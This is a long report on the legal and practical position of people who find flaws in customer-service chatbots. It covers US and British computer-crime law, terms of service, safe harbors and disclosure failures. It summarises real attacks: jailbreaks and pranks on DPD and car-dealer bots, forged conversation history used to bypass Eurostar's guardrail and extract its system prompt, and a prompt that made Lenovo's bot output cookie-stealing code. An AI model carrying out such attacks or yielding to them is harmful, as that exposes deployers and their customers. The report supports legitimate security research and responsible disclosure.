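| | Public exploitation | Open bug bounty | Private jailbreak bounty | Public event or contest | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Testers** | Potentially millions, mostly amateurs | Anyone who accepts the rules; skilled researchers have the advantage | Vetted applicants, often with relevant expertise | Hundreds or thousands, from beginners to professionals | A few specialists |
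| **Scope** | Whatever users think of | Mainly harm to other users, accounts or data | Universal jailbreaks on a few dangerous subjects | The organisers' challenges | Agreed with the company; can include internal systems |
| **Proof** | Often only a screenshot | Steps that staff can repeat; at least 50% success for OpenAI agent hijacks | Harmful answers to a fixed set of questions | Logged conversations and a judge's decision | Direct access to systems and staff |
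| **Cost to the company** | No fee, but possible losses and embarrassment | Up to $7,500 for OpenAI safety flaws and $172,000 for security flaws, plus triage | $35,000 to $50,000 per universal jailbreak | Prizes, organisers and computing | Staff time and access to confidential work |
| **Consent** | None | Yes, within published rules | Yes, after an application | Yes, for the chosen systems | Yes, by individual agreement |
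| **Secrecy** | Usually none if the user posts; total if a thief keeps quiet | Usually until the company has had time to respond | Strict, in Anthropic's case even after a fix | Varies; organisers often publish overall results | Public reports with some redactions |
| **Follow-up** | Depends on whether the company notices | Staff assess the report and may fix the flaw | Developer can use the results to improve its safeguards | Developers receive the data | Evaluators can question staff and return to a problem |

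## Legal risks for the people who find flaws

Under the main computer-crime laws in the United States and Britain, liability depends on whether a person had authorisation. A company that runs a bounty or a contest gives testers permission in advance, but nobody gave Ashley Beauchamp permission to make DPD's bot swear. Legislators wrote these laws decades before customers could talk to software in plain English, and lawyers disagree about how they apply to chatbots.

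In practice, the legal risk seems small for someone who only gets a bot to write something silly. It is much greater for someone who accesses another customer's data, disrupts the service or tries to keep what the bot gave away.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has. Courts apply it to almost anything connected to the internet. Companies can also sue under it, typically if they lost at least $5,000.

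American courts long disagreed about whether someone could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act just by breaking a website's rules. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law in Van Buren v. United States. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for information to sell to a buyer who was part of an FBI sting. The Court ruled 6–3 in his favour, according to *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*. The majority compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. Van Buren had permission to use the database, so using it for an improper purpose was not hacking.

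Anyone can use a car dealer's chat window, so Chris White seems to have had permission to access it. If so, his question about fluid flow was at most a misuse of that access.

Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, consider the question less settled. Under Van Buren, a person who may use one part of a computer system can still break the law by obtaining information from another part that is off limits. The Court had files, folders and databases in mind, and it is unclear what counts as an "area" of a language model. A customer who gets a bot to reveal its system prompt may have exceeded authorised access if a court treats the chat window and the system prompt as separate areas.

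Albert and colleagues find support for two readings in the Court's opinion. Some passages suggest that the user has to enter the forbidden area. A customer who only types into the chat window doesn't enter it, and is more like a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into telling a secret. Other passages suggest that obtaining information from a forbidden area is enough, however the user gets it. Albert and colleagues conclude that there is a reasonable case for treating even well-meant prompt injection as a violation, but that courts could also read the law more narrowly.

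Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that a model's content restrictions are a gate made of code, and that anyone who deliberately gets past them with a prompt has accessed the computer without authorisation. He compares this to SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers plainly illegal. In Kilovaty's view, the user still obtains information from a computer even though the model generates its answer instead of retrieving it from storage.

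The comparison with SQL injection is weaker than it looks. SQL injection gets an attacker into a database that the software was supposed to keep closed, whereas a system prompt that tells a bot to discuss only cars is just a request in English. Kilovaty himself cites Kerr's distinction between a real barrier and a "speed bump", and admits that it is hard to apply to AI. A restriction that gives way after a customer asks twice more, as DPD's did, looks like a speed bump. He is mainly worried about people who generate malicious code or sexual images of children, and he wants to criminalise only a limited subset of prompt injections.

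His argument fits some technical attacks better. A visitor who alters web traffic to forge messages from the operator, as Kaya and colleagues did with chatbot plugins, does something the chat window doesn't allow, so a court could more easily see it as getting around a gate.

### Damage, hidden instructions and other people's accounts

Another part of the CFAA covers anyone who knowingly sends a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer. It applies regardless of which areas the user could enter. Damage means harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system, so Albert and colleagues think that merely extracting a secret probably wouldn't count. Slowing or stopping the service for other people could count. In an earlier case, a federal appeals court found that a company had a valid claim of damage against a labour union whose campaign of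 calls and emails had clogged its systems.

The DPD poem damaged nothing in this sense. The Taco Bell customer who ordered 18,000 cups of water came closer to causing damage, since he seemingly crashed the ordering system. But a prosecutor would have to prove that he intended it, and he reportedly just wanted a human to take his order.

Indirect prompt injection is harder to fit into the law. If someone hides an instruction in a product review, an innocent customer's request makes the bot read it. Albert and colleagues note that the customer has no criminal intent and the attacker hasn't directly accessed the bot. A prosecutor could argue that the attacker used the customer as a tool, but Albert and colleagues call this a novel theory. *Ignore Prior Instructions* also argues that cybercrime law does not cover indirect injection. It may be bad policy for the law to cover direct injection more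 easily, because a planted instruction can harm strangers, while most direct injections affect only the person typing.

The law is much clearer about accessing other people's accounts. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Justice Department still considers it a crime for someone authorized to use only their own account on a service to access another person's. The people who took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support bot would have little hope of defending themselves by saying that they had only asked the bot. Inti De Ceukelaire's attacks on support agents also reached other people's data, and a researcher who tried them on a company without a bug bounty program would be taking a serious risk.

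### How far prosecutors and free-speech law protect testers

In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The department defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve safety. A prankster who wants a funny screenshot doesn't obviously qualify. But the policy also rules out charging anyone, prankster or researcher, solely for breaking the terms of service of a website open to the public.

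Albert and colleagues point out that the department could change this policy at any time. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing or bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) concludes that Van Buren and the changed attitude of federal prosecutors have reduced but not eliminated the danger to researchers, and that companies have begun to rely on other claims, such as breach of contract.

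A prankster could also argue that a sentence in English is speech, which the First Amendment protects. The closest precedent Albert and colleagues found dates from 2008, when Boston's transit authority tried to stop three students from giving a DEF CON talk about riding the subway for free. The authority claimed the talk would transmit damaging information to a computer. The judge suggested that this stretched the law too far, but the case was settled before any court wrote a full opinion. But a court could decide that a prompt is more like computer code, which gets less protection because of what it does.

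New AI laws have not yet helped the people who find flaws. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026) reviewed ten state bills on the most advanced AI models. The bills regulate developers, not researchers, and none includes a safe harbor for security research done with AI. The Michigan bill would require developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model assists. A developer could respond by more quickly cutting off anyone whose requests look like hacking.

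### The Computer Misuse Act in Britain

DPD's customer and the shop with the 80% discount were in Britain, where the relevant law is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Its basic offence is very broad. A person commits it by making a computer perform any function in order to get access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The prosecutor doesn't have to show damage, or even that the attempt worked.

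A customer who types into a chatbot makes a computer perform a function, but it's less clear whether the customer lacks authorisation. DPD invited customers to use its bot, and it would be hard to prove that Beauchamp knew he wasn't allowed to ask for a poem. A customer who asks for a stranger's address is in a much weaker position. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee, the House of Lords held that permission to look at some accounts didn't extend to others of the same kind. No British court seems to have decided how this applies to a chatbot.

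The Act has no defence for good-faith research, so researchers depend on prosecutors to decide that a case would not be in the public interest. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a researcher who told a senior police officer about having entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer advised the researcher not to worry, which may be realistic but is not an assurance that anyone can show to an insurer.

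In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, "as long as they meet certain safeguards", according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025). The government included a reform of the Act in the King's Speech in May 2026, but people briefed on the plans told The Record that the safeguards were extremely strict. The defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and only British nationals with a particular accreditation could use it. About 300 people hold that accreditation, or 0.4% of the country's cybersecurity workforce. They would have to do the work themselves and stop as soon as they identified a flaw.

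This would be almost useless for chatbots. A tester has to talk to a bot to find out what it will do, which is more than scanning. The tester also has to repeat a prompt to show that a failure is real, which the rule about stopping would forbid.

The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal and had to balance legitimate research against national security. Computer Weekly quoted an industry call for a public-interest defence as the minimum researchers need. Parliament has since passed the *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 8 July, according to its factsheet page. The government introduced it to deal with espionage, sabotage and other threats from foreign states, and it is not a general defence for people who test chatbots.

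### Terms of service and account bans

Testers are more likely to get into trouble over a company's terms of service than over computer-crime law, though the law gets most of the attention. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and attempts to bypass guardrails. A company can enforce such terms by suing for breach of contract or closing the user's account.

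A company that sues a user for breaking its terms has to show that the user agreed to them. That is easy if the user clicked a button to open an account, but much harder if the terms were behind a link at the bottom of a parcel firm's website. The company also has to show a loss that contract law will compensate, which usually excludes embarrassment.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, identify another problem, particular to AI. Companies normally restrict what people do with software through a copyright licence, but model outputs are largely not copyrightable, and the models themselves may not be either. Some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. The terms also bind only people who agreed to them, so a stranger who reposts a screenshot hasn't breached them. Henderson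 and Lemley argue that companies and legislators shouldn't assume the restrictions would survive in court, though they don't claim that every restriction is void.

A company can ban an account without going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. In their example, an artist was testing whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, which cost the artist hundreds of dollars. It also blocked email addresses and credit cards to make new accounts harder to open.

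Of the seven companies that Longpre and colleagues compared, only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney seemed to have an appeals process. The comparison dates from early 2024, and the companies have since rewritten many of their policies. Some of the people the team spoke to chose milder tests, or shared results only with friends, because they didn't know how a company would react. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the team and their colleagues, so it leaves out anyone who had already given up on this kind of work.

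Bans matter much less to the people in the famous pranks than to researchers. The Watsonville bot was open to anyone who visited the website, but a researcher who studies a model for years can't work without an account. Bans therefore most affect the people most likely to write a careful report.

### Copyright law's ban on circumvention

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A company could sue under it, and a person who violates it wilfully for commercial gain can face criminal charges. Congress had locks on films and software in mind, but security researchers found the rule an obstacle, so they asked for an exemption and got one.

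The ban probably wouldn't apply to most pranks, because a guardrail that stops a car dealer's bot from writing poetry doesn't protect an existing poem. It could more plausibly apply to extracting a system prompt, which somebody wrote and may have wanted to hide, though a short list of instructions may not be original enough for copyright. Henderson and Lemley expect this law, like the CFAA, to be of limited use to AI companies.

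In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption from section 1201 so that researchers could investigate bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024 on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The Office took the researchers' concerns seriously but concluded that their difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account.

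The Office refused the exemption but didn't find that prompting a chatbot breaks the law. The refusal still leaves AI researchers without the explicit protection that other security researchers have. The Office reviews exemptions every three years, and the next set is due in October 2027.

### Whether a one-dollar car is a binding deal

A person who tries to keep what a bot gave away has different legal problems. The Watsonville bot's reply to Chris Bakke described its one-dollar deal as legally binding, but that description doesn't by itself make the deal binding.

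The dealer couldn't get out of the sale just because a machine had agreed to it. Nearly every US state has a law that lets software form a contract with a person even if no employee reviews the deal. But a court would still ask whether a reasonable person in Bakke's position would have believed that the dealer meant to sell. Bakke had told the bot to agree with everything and had supplied the words about a binding offer himself, so he could hardly claim that he took them as the dealer's decision.

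If a court found that a contract existed, the dealer could ask to cancel it for unilateral mistake, meaning that only one side was wrong about something basic to the deal. Courts are most willing to allow this when the other side knew or should have known about the mistake, or when enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair.

A close California precedent, Donovan v. RRL Corp., also involved a car dealer. A newspaper's error led the dealer to advertise a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995, and a customer who knew nothing of the error tried to buy it at the advertised price. In 2001 the state's supreme court held that the two sides had made a contract but let the dealer cancel it. That customer was honest and still couldn't keep a discount of about a third, so one who engineered a discount of more than 99.99% would have no realistic chance.

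English law leads to a similar result for the shop with the 80% discount. In Hartog v Colin & Shields (1939), a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound that should have been per piece, which made the skins far too cheap. The court refused to enforce the sale because the buyer must have realised the seller had made a mistake. Someone who spends an hour talking a bot up to 80% is in much the same position as that buyer. The shop could also argue, more simply, that it never agreed to the lower price because its checkout rejected the code.

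The deposit slightly weakens the shop's position. If an employee had read the code in the order comments and confirmed the order anyway, the customer could argue that a human had accepted the discount.

### When keeping the gain becomes fraud

A person who lies to a chatbot to get a cheap car may commit a crime. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, someone who dishonestly makes a false statement to gain something or cause a loss commits fraud. The Act expressly includes false statements made to a machine, so a defendant can't argue that nobody was deceived. American prosecutors can use the federal wire fraud law, which covers schemes to get money or property by false pretences over the internet.

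Colin Fraser falsely told the Watsonville bot that he was a manager, but nothing suggests that he wanted the discounted Trax. If he had tried to collect it, the conversation would have been evidence against him. The British customer's case is less clear. Pressing a bot for a bigger discount isn't a lie, and people often haggle with shop assistants. A prosecutor would probably focus on the customer's typing a rejected code into the order, if that amounted to a dishonest claim that the discount was genuine.

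Researchers who lie to a bot to test it also run some risk. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* catalogues security research methods that someone could call deception. A fraud charge is unlikely if a tester pretends to be a manager and stops once the bot accepts the claim, because the tester has gained nothing. Cancelling any order at once and telling the company would make a charge even less likely.

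### The honest customer in Moffatt v. Air Canada

Customers who believe what a bot tells them are in a much stronger legal position. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The bot wrongly told him that he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline didn't give the reduction after a trip and refused to pay.

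Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

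The tribunal based its ruling on negligent misrepresentation, not contract. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to give accurate information and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the bot's promise. Bakke could not have shown reasonable reliance. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada, but courts elsewhere could easily adopt its reasoning.

A company can therefore be at fault for what its bot promises one customer but not for what it promises another. If the British shop's bot had offered 25% off to someone who only asked about discounts, the customer could reasonably have believed it, because shops often run promotions like that. A company that dismisses every bad promise as a prank may overlook the ones that could cost it money in court.

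### Whether anyone has gone to court over a prank

No company or prosecutor appears to have taken anyone to court merely for a chatbot prank. News coverage of the exploits at Watsonville, DPD and Taco Bell reports no lawsuit or criminal charge against a user, and neither Albert and colleagues nor Kilovaty cite a case that decides whether prompt injection is hacking. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone further than suspending accounts and sought damages or a court order for a breach of its terms.

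The nearest case is much more serious than a prank. That same month, Microsoft sued a group in a federal court in Virginia under the CFAA, section 1201 and other laws. It accused them of using stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI service, bypassing the guardrails to make harmful images, and selling others the means to do the same. The stolen credentials gave Microsoft a claim of unauthorised access that it wouldn't have had against someone typing into a public chat window.

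OpenAI has used the word "hacked" in court to describe the use of prompts alone. The New York Times had sued it for copyright infringement, relying partly on articles that ChatGPT had reproduced. In February 2024, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used "deceptive prompts" that broke OpenAI's terms to get these results. OpenAI was defending itself and did not sue the newspaper for hacking, but researchers noticed the choice of words.

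The lack of cases is reassuring but doesn't settle the law. A company gains little by suing a customer whose joke has already embarrassed it, but the next person it considers suing may attract less sympathy. Many disputes also end before they reach a court. Albert and colleagues point to an online archive of decades of legal threats against security researchers. An accusation alone can also do harm, as when Eurostar suggested that people who had tested its chatbot were engaged in blackmail.

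A company could include the cost of repairing a flaw in a claim against the researcher who reported it. The CFAA defines loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, and *Shooting the Messenger* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) examines what happens when companies count the repair of a flaw that somebody disclosed to them. If the researcher broke the law in finding the flaw, reporting it could then help the company reach the $5,000 loss threshold.

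### Safe harbors

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to protect good-faith testers. One was a legal safe harbor, under which the company would not sue people who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.

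A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. Companies would try not to penalise good-faith research, would reinstate accounts they had suspended by mistake and would give researchers a transparent way to appeal. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, so a company couldn't admit only those it liked.

In return, researchers would test only the systems covered, avoid harm to users and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. If they came across private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

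Several companies already had safe harbors, but these mainly covered research on conventional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone who was acting in good faith, but a researcher would need protection in a dispute over exactly that question. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. More than 350 other people signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to Albert and colleagues.

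HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, turned much of this idea into a standard text in January 2026. A company that adopts its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service and to support researchers if a third party pursues them. The text covers tests of a model's behaviour, including tests for unintended outputs and for ways around its safety measures, such as jailbreaks. Many conventional safe harbors leave out jailbreaks.

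Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older safe harbor for conventional security research is on by default in new programmes. Companies that opt in get a badge on their programme page. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs among its customers, but it doesn't name any company that has adopted the AI safe harbor. Testers therefore can't assume that a HackerOne customer has adopted it, but they can check the programme page for the badge.

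### Why a prankster is still outside

A prankster's purpose, rather than the lack of advance notice, is the obstacle to safe harbor protection. HackerOne recommends that a safe harbor cover good-faith research by default, even if the researcher hadn't accepted any rules before starting. But its definition of good-faith security research requires people to access a system solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and to use what they learn mainly to make it safer. Beauchamp wanted to get his parcel and then to amuse himself. Posting the result to embarrass the company, without telling it first, is also hard to describe as responsible disclosure.

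The protection may also cover only one of the companies behind a chatbot. HackerOne's text applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If the Watsonville dealer had adopted it, a tester would still have had to work out whether the dealer controlled the bot, which Fullpath had built on OpenAI's model. The dealer's promise would not have bound Fullpath or OpenAI. Few car dealers or small shops are likely to have such a policy.

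A company can't promise immunity from criminal prosecution. If it says it authorised a test, that should carry great weight, because liability under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on whether access was authorised. But some content is illegal to generate for any reason, and Longpre and colleagues say that only governments can reliably protect testers in those cases.

### Why companies keep their restrictions

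Companies have good reasons not to permit everything, since a person who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher. Because filters don't catch everything, Henderson and Lemley describe terms of use as developers' main hope for private enforcement against misuse. They accept that weaker terms would leave developers with even fewer ways to prevent harm, but they would prefer legislators to decide which uses to forbid.

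The British government also fears that a broad defence in its own law would give malicious hackers legal cover, according to The Record. A deployer also has duties to its other customers. A parcel firm that let anyone test whether its bot leaks addresses would be inviting strangers to collect real people's addresses, and it might have to report each successful test as a data breach.

Longpre and colleagues reply that their safe harbor would protect only people who could show afterwards that they had followed the rules. A thief who sold customer data would fail that test whatever he had called himself. This argument is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the conduct in question. It works less well for account bans, because a company that sees someone extracting dangerous information can't wait months to find out what the person does with it. Prior approval by a university would help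 with bans, but it would exclude the amateurs who find so many of the flaws.

These arguments support firm rules about private data, disruption and dangerous information, but they give a company little reason to threaten a customer over a rude poem. In a short notice beside the chat window, a deployer could allow people to test the bot with their own account and data, forbid them to access anyone else's, and give an address for reports.

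## How findings reach the company and the public

A reporting address helps only if people who find flaws use it and someone reads the reports. Many people who find flaws never contact the company. Some post the exploit immediately, and others share it only with people who also want to use it.

### Posting, reporting and keeping quiet

If someone posts an exploit immediately, the company learns of it at the same time as would-be imitators, or later. Fullpath found out about Chris White's exploit at Watsonville when imitators set off an automatic alert. A company without such monitoring may first hear of an exploit from a journalist. The public also learns of the exploit early, but most readers can't tell whether the screenshot is genuine.

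In coordinated disclosure, the finder privately gives the company enough detail to repeat the exploit, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. Customers don't learn of the flaw until publication, so they keep using a bot that the company knows is faulty. Other companies with the same weakness usually don't find out until then either, unless someone warns them.

A flaw can also circulate privately among the people who exploit it. Users on Discord kept one family of jailbreaks to themselves for months, and attackers used the flaw in Meta's support bot for weeks before Meta found it. In such cases the company learns about the flaw from its logs, its losses or a member of the group who talks, and customers may not find out until they lose their accounts.

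Some people who post exploits online would have reported them privately if they had known how. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know what reporting options existed, and developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. The team thinks this confusion helps explain why so many jailbreaks end up on social media. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, so people who broke a company's terms to find a flaw may be reluctant to report it.

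*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public reporting channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI problems in their policies. A car dealer or small shop that merely uses a chatbot is presumably even less likely to have a policy.

### Eurostar's lost report

Eurostar, which runs trains between London and continental Europe, had a vulnerability disclosure policy. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, a researcher at the security firm Pen Test Partners was planning a train journey when he came across weaknesses in Eurostar's chatbot.

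*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes four related flaws found by the researcher, Ross Donald, and quotes at length from his post. The customer's browser sent the whole conversation to the server with every new message, but the server checked only the latest message. Donald could therefore write a harmless last message and alter the earlier ones, which went to the model as trusted text. He bypassed the guardrail this way and then got the bot to reveal its system prompt and the name of the model.

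He also got the bot to include his own HTML, the code that browsers turn into web pages, in its replies. The chat window displayed the HTML without checking it, so a malicious reply could have run a script in the browser. The server also accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages. Donald suspected that an attacker could combine these two flaws to put a script into another customer's chat, but he didn't test this.

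Donald emailed Eurostar's disclosure address on 11 June 2025 and again on 18 June, but nobody answered. On 7 July his colleague Ken Munro wrote to Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn. According to Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*, a summary of a report in The Register, Eurostar told the testers about a week later to use the disclosure programme, which they had already done, and on 31 July they learned that Eurostar had no record of their report.

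Eurostar had outsourced its disclosure programme after Donald's first email and opened a new page with a form. Donald wondered in his post how many other reports had been lost in the change. A company can fairly easily avoid losing reports this way by keeping the old address open and sending itself a test report whenever it changes provider.

According to Pen Test Partners, a Eurostar security executive suggested on LinkedIn that the firm's continued attempts to draw attention to the problem could look like blackmail. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) quotes Donald's reply that blackmail requires a threat "and there was of course no threat". Eurostar later acknowledged that it had overlooked the original email. Pen Test Partners published its findings on 22 December, 194 days after the first report.

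A Eurostar spokesperson told City AM, in *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk, because all of it was behind a login. The company called the bot an experimental service, said it encouraged responsible disclosure, and said any issues found in early testing "were addressed promptly". City AM quotes no response to the blackmail remark.

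Donald wrote that his prompt injection exposed nothing belonging to other users, which supports the claim about data. The word "promptly" is harder to accept, because Eurostar had no record of the first email 50 days after it was sent. It might be accurate if it refers to the time between finding the email and starting repairs. Eurostar's engineers might also have found the same problems on their own, and Donald says his firm still doesn't know whether anyone was already investigating them.

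### Lenovo's support bot

The private route worked much better at Lenovo that summer. Researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found that one 400-character message could make Lena, Lenovo's support bot, produce an answer containing harmful code. Fisher (2025) explains in *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* that the code could steal session cookies, the small pieces of data that keep people logged in, from Lenovo's support staff. An attacker with a stolen cookie could have entered the support system without a password, read live chats and perhaps looked through old ones. Fisher found no sign that anyone had done so.

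The researchers discovered the flaw on 22 July 2025 and reported it the same day, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*. Lenovo acknowledged the report on 6 August and had dealt with the flaw by 18 August, when Cybernews published its article. Lenovo thanked the researchers for letting it make the repair "without putting our customers at risk".

Even so, Lenovo took 15 days to acknowledge the report. A finder who has waited two weeks can't tell whether the company is slow or has lost the email, and may give up or post the exploit. A quick acknowledgement would show that the report had arrived. If Eurostar had promised to reply within three business days, as Anthropic does, Donald would have known by 16 June that something had gone wrong.

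The two cases also differ in ways besides how the companies responded. Cybernews is a publication, so Lenovo could expect an article whatever it did. The Cybernews researchers could also show a danger to Lenovo's own staff, which is easier to recognise as urgent than a leaked system prompt.

### Were Eurostar's flaws vulnerabilities?

A developer of an open-source red-teaming tool objected that most of what Pen Test Partners had shown wasn't a vulnerability. The developer argued that to count as one, a finding must involve crossing a security boundary, such as the one between two customers' accounts, and show actual harm.

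Judged that way, the Eurostar findings seem minor. Getting past the guardrail of a help bot that has no tools lets a person steer what it writes, which people can do with any language model. System prompts aren't necessarily secret, and some developers publish theirs. The developer accepted that displaying unchecked HTML was a real web bug. But Donald had shown it only in his own browser, and bug bounty programmes commonly refuse to pay for flaws that users can exploit only against themselves. Nobody had shown that the unchecked identifiers let a user open anyone else's chat.

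The developer is right about the harm, and Donald himself thought the risk would be greater if Eurostar connected the bot to personal data. The developer's argument about the guardrail is weaker. Eight of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied had the same weakness, and forging the conversation history made attacks three to eight times as effective as typing alone. The increase at Eurostar may have been smaller if Donald couldn't forge messages from the operator, which the published accounts don't specify.

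As with Eurostar's HTML bug, answers from Lenovo's chatbot, Lena, reached a browser without proper checks, and the danger extended to support staff. This doesn't prove that Eurostar's bot could have harmed other people, but Donald's worry was realistic.

An outside tester may also be unable to demonstrate harm without breaking the rules. To prove that the server would open a stranger's conversation, Donald would have had to try to open one, which the programme's rules and perhaps the law would have forbidden. Eurostar could have checked with two of its own test accounts. A company can sensibly require demonstrated harm before paying a bounty, but if it also requires it before investigating, it will miss flaws that only it can safely confirm.

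A minor flaw can become serious when a chatbot gets new abilities. Kaya and colleagues report that by April 2025 many plugins had begun to offer tools. Within three months, more than 100 chatbots that used one of these plugins had enabled tools, and 42 of them had tools defined by the website's owner. Leaked descriptions suggest that these custom tools could look up orders, query databases and help recover passwords. An owner who adds such a tool may not know that the guardrail meant to protect it doesn't work.

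Eurostar therefore probably had four low-severity flaws, at least one of them a plain bug, and good reason to fix them before expanding the bot, but it couldn't have known their severity until someone read the email.

### Who should receive the report

Donald knew which company to write to, but customers may not, because they usually see only the deployer's brand, even when the supplier or the model developer has to fix the problem. A shop's bot might reveal an email address from an uploaded file, let visitors forge the conversation history and give instructions for making a poison. Three different companies may have to fix these flaws, but a customer would report all three to the shop.

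The shop may not know where to send reports either. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and, because laws differ between countries, the user's location. Most of the 12 reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave a blank space for details. A car dealer's customer could probably supply only the location.

Kaya and colleagues avoided this problem because they could identify each plugin from a web page's code. In October 2024 they sent private reports to the suppliers of the eight plugins with the forgery flaw instead of writing to the owners of some 8,000 websites. Four suppliers replied within three days. By December the supplier of the most widely used plugin had moved the conversation history onto its own server, which protected even customers who had never heard of the flaw. An ordinary shopper who noticed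 something odd would have written to one website owner, and the report might have gone no further.

Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when several models may have the same flaw. Someone who wants to alert every affected developer therefore has to fill in several forms. These range from seven fields on OpenAI's security bounty form to 53 on one from MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation. Computer security already has coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps pass reports among affected companies, but few AI researchers seem to know about it.

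Majumdar and colleagues propose similar centres for AI, with tags that work like subscriptions. Meta, for example, would automatically receive any report tagged with the name of its Llama 3.3 model. FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, does part of this. The finder answers six required questions and chooses which developers, security agencies and databases receive the report. The team hasn't yet measured whether this leads to more reports or faster repairs. The tool does little for a flaw in a parcel firm's own settings, which the finder would still have to report to the firm.

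Posting in public does solve the routing problem, if crudely. White didn't need to know that Fullpath existed for his screenshots to reach it.

### What feedback buttons and databases record

The easiest way to report a bad answer is the feedback button beside it. The button can attach the conversation, which is better evidence than a screenshot, but the report goes only to whoever operates the button. Longpre and colleagues found, for example, that OpenAI's form for reporting content covers safety incidents in OpenAI's own systems, doesn't allow anonymous reports, and has no provision for sharing reports with other organisations or publishing them. Users who are happy with an answer, such as a customer who has talked a bot into an 80% discount, also have no reason to report it.

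Security specialists use public identifiers to track software flaws. The best known are CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, which let everyone who runs a program check whether their version has a particular flaw. They work quite well for plugins but poorly for the DPD poem, because DPD ran the bot itself and customers had no faulty version to update.

A list of CVEs also shows only what people have looked for. The two most popular WordPress plugins in the study by Kaya and colleagues each had more than ten CVEs for familiar web flaws such as SQL injection, but no one had reported that visitors could forge the conversation.

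AI incident databases cover events that a CVE would leave out. The AI Incident Database accepts reports about any AI system, including anonymous ones, and publishes them. It holds the Cybernews report on Lenovo, which includes the company's statement, and has entries for Tay, the one-dollar Tahoe and the DPD bot. But according to the survey by Longpre and colleagues, the database doesn't coordinate with other organisations, so the deployer may not hear of a problem recorded there.

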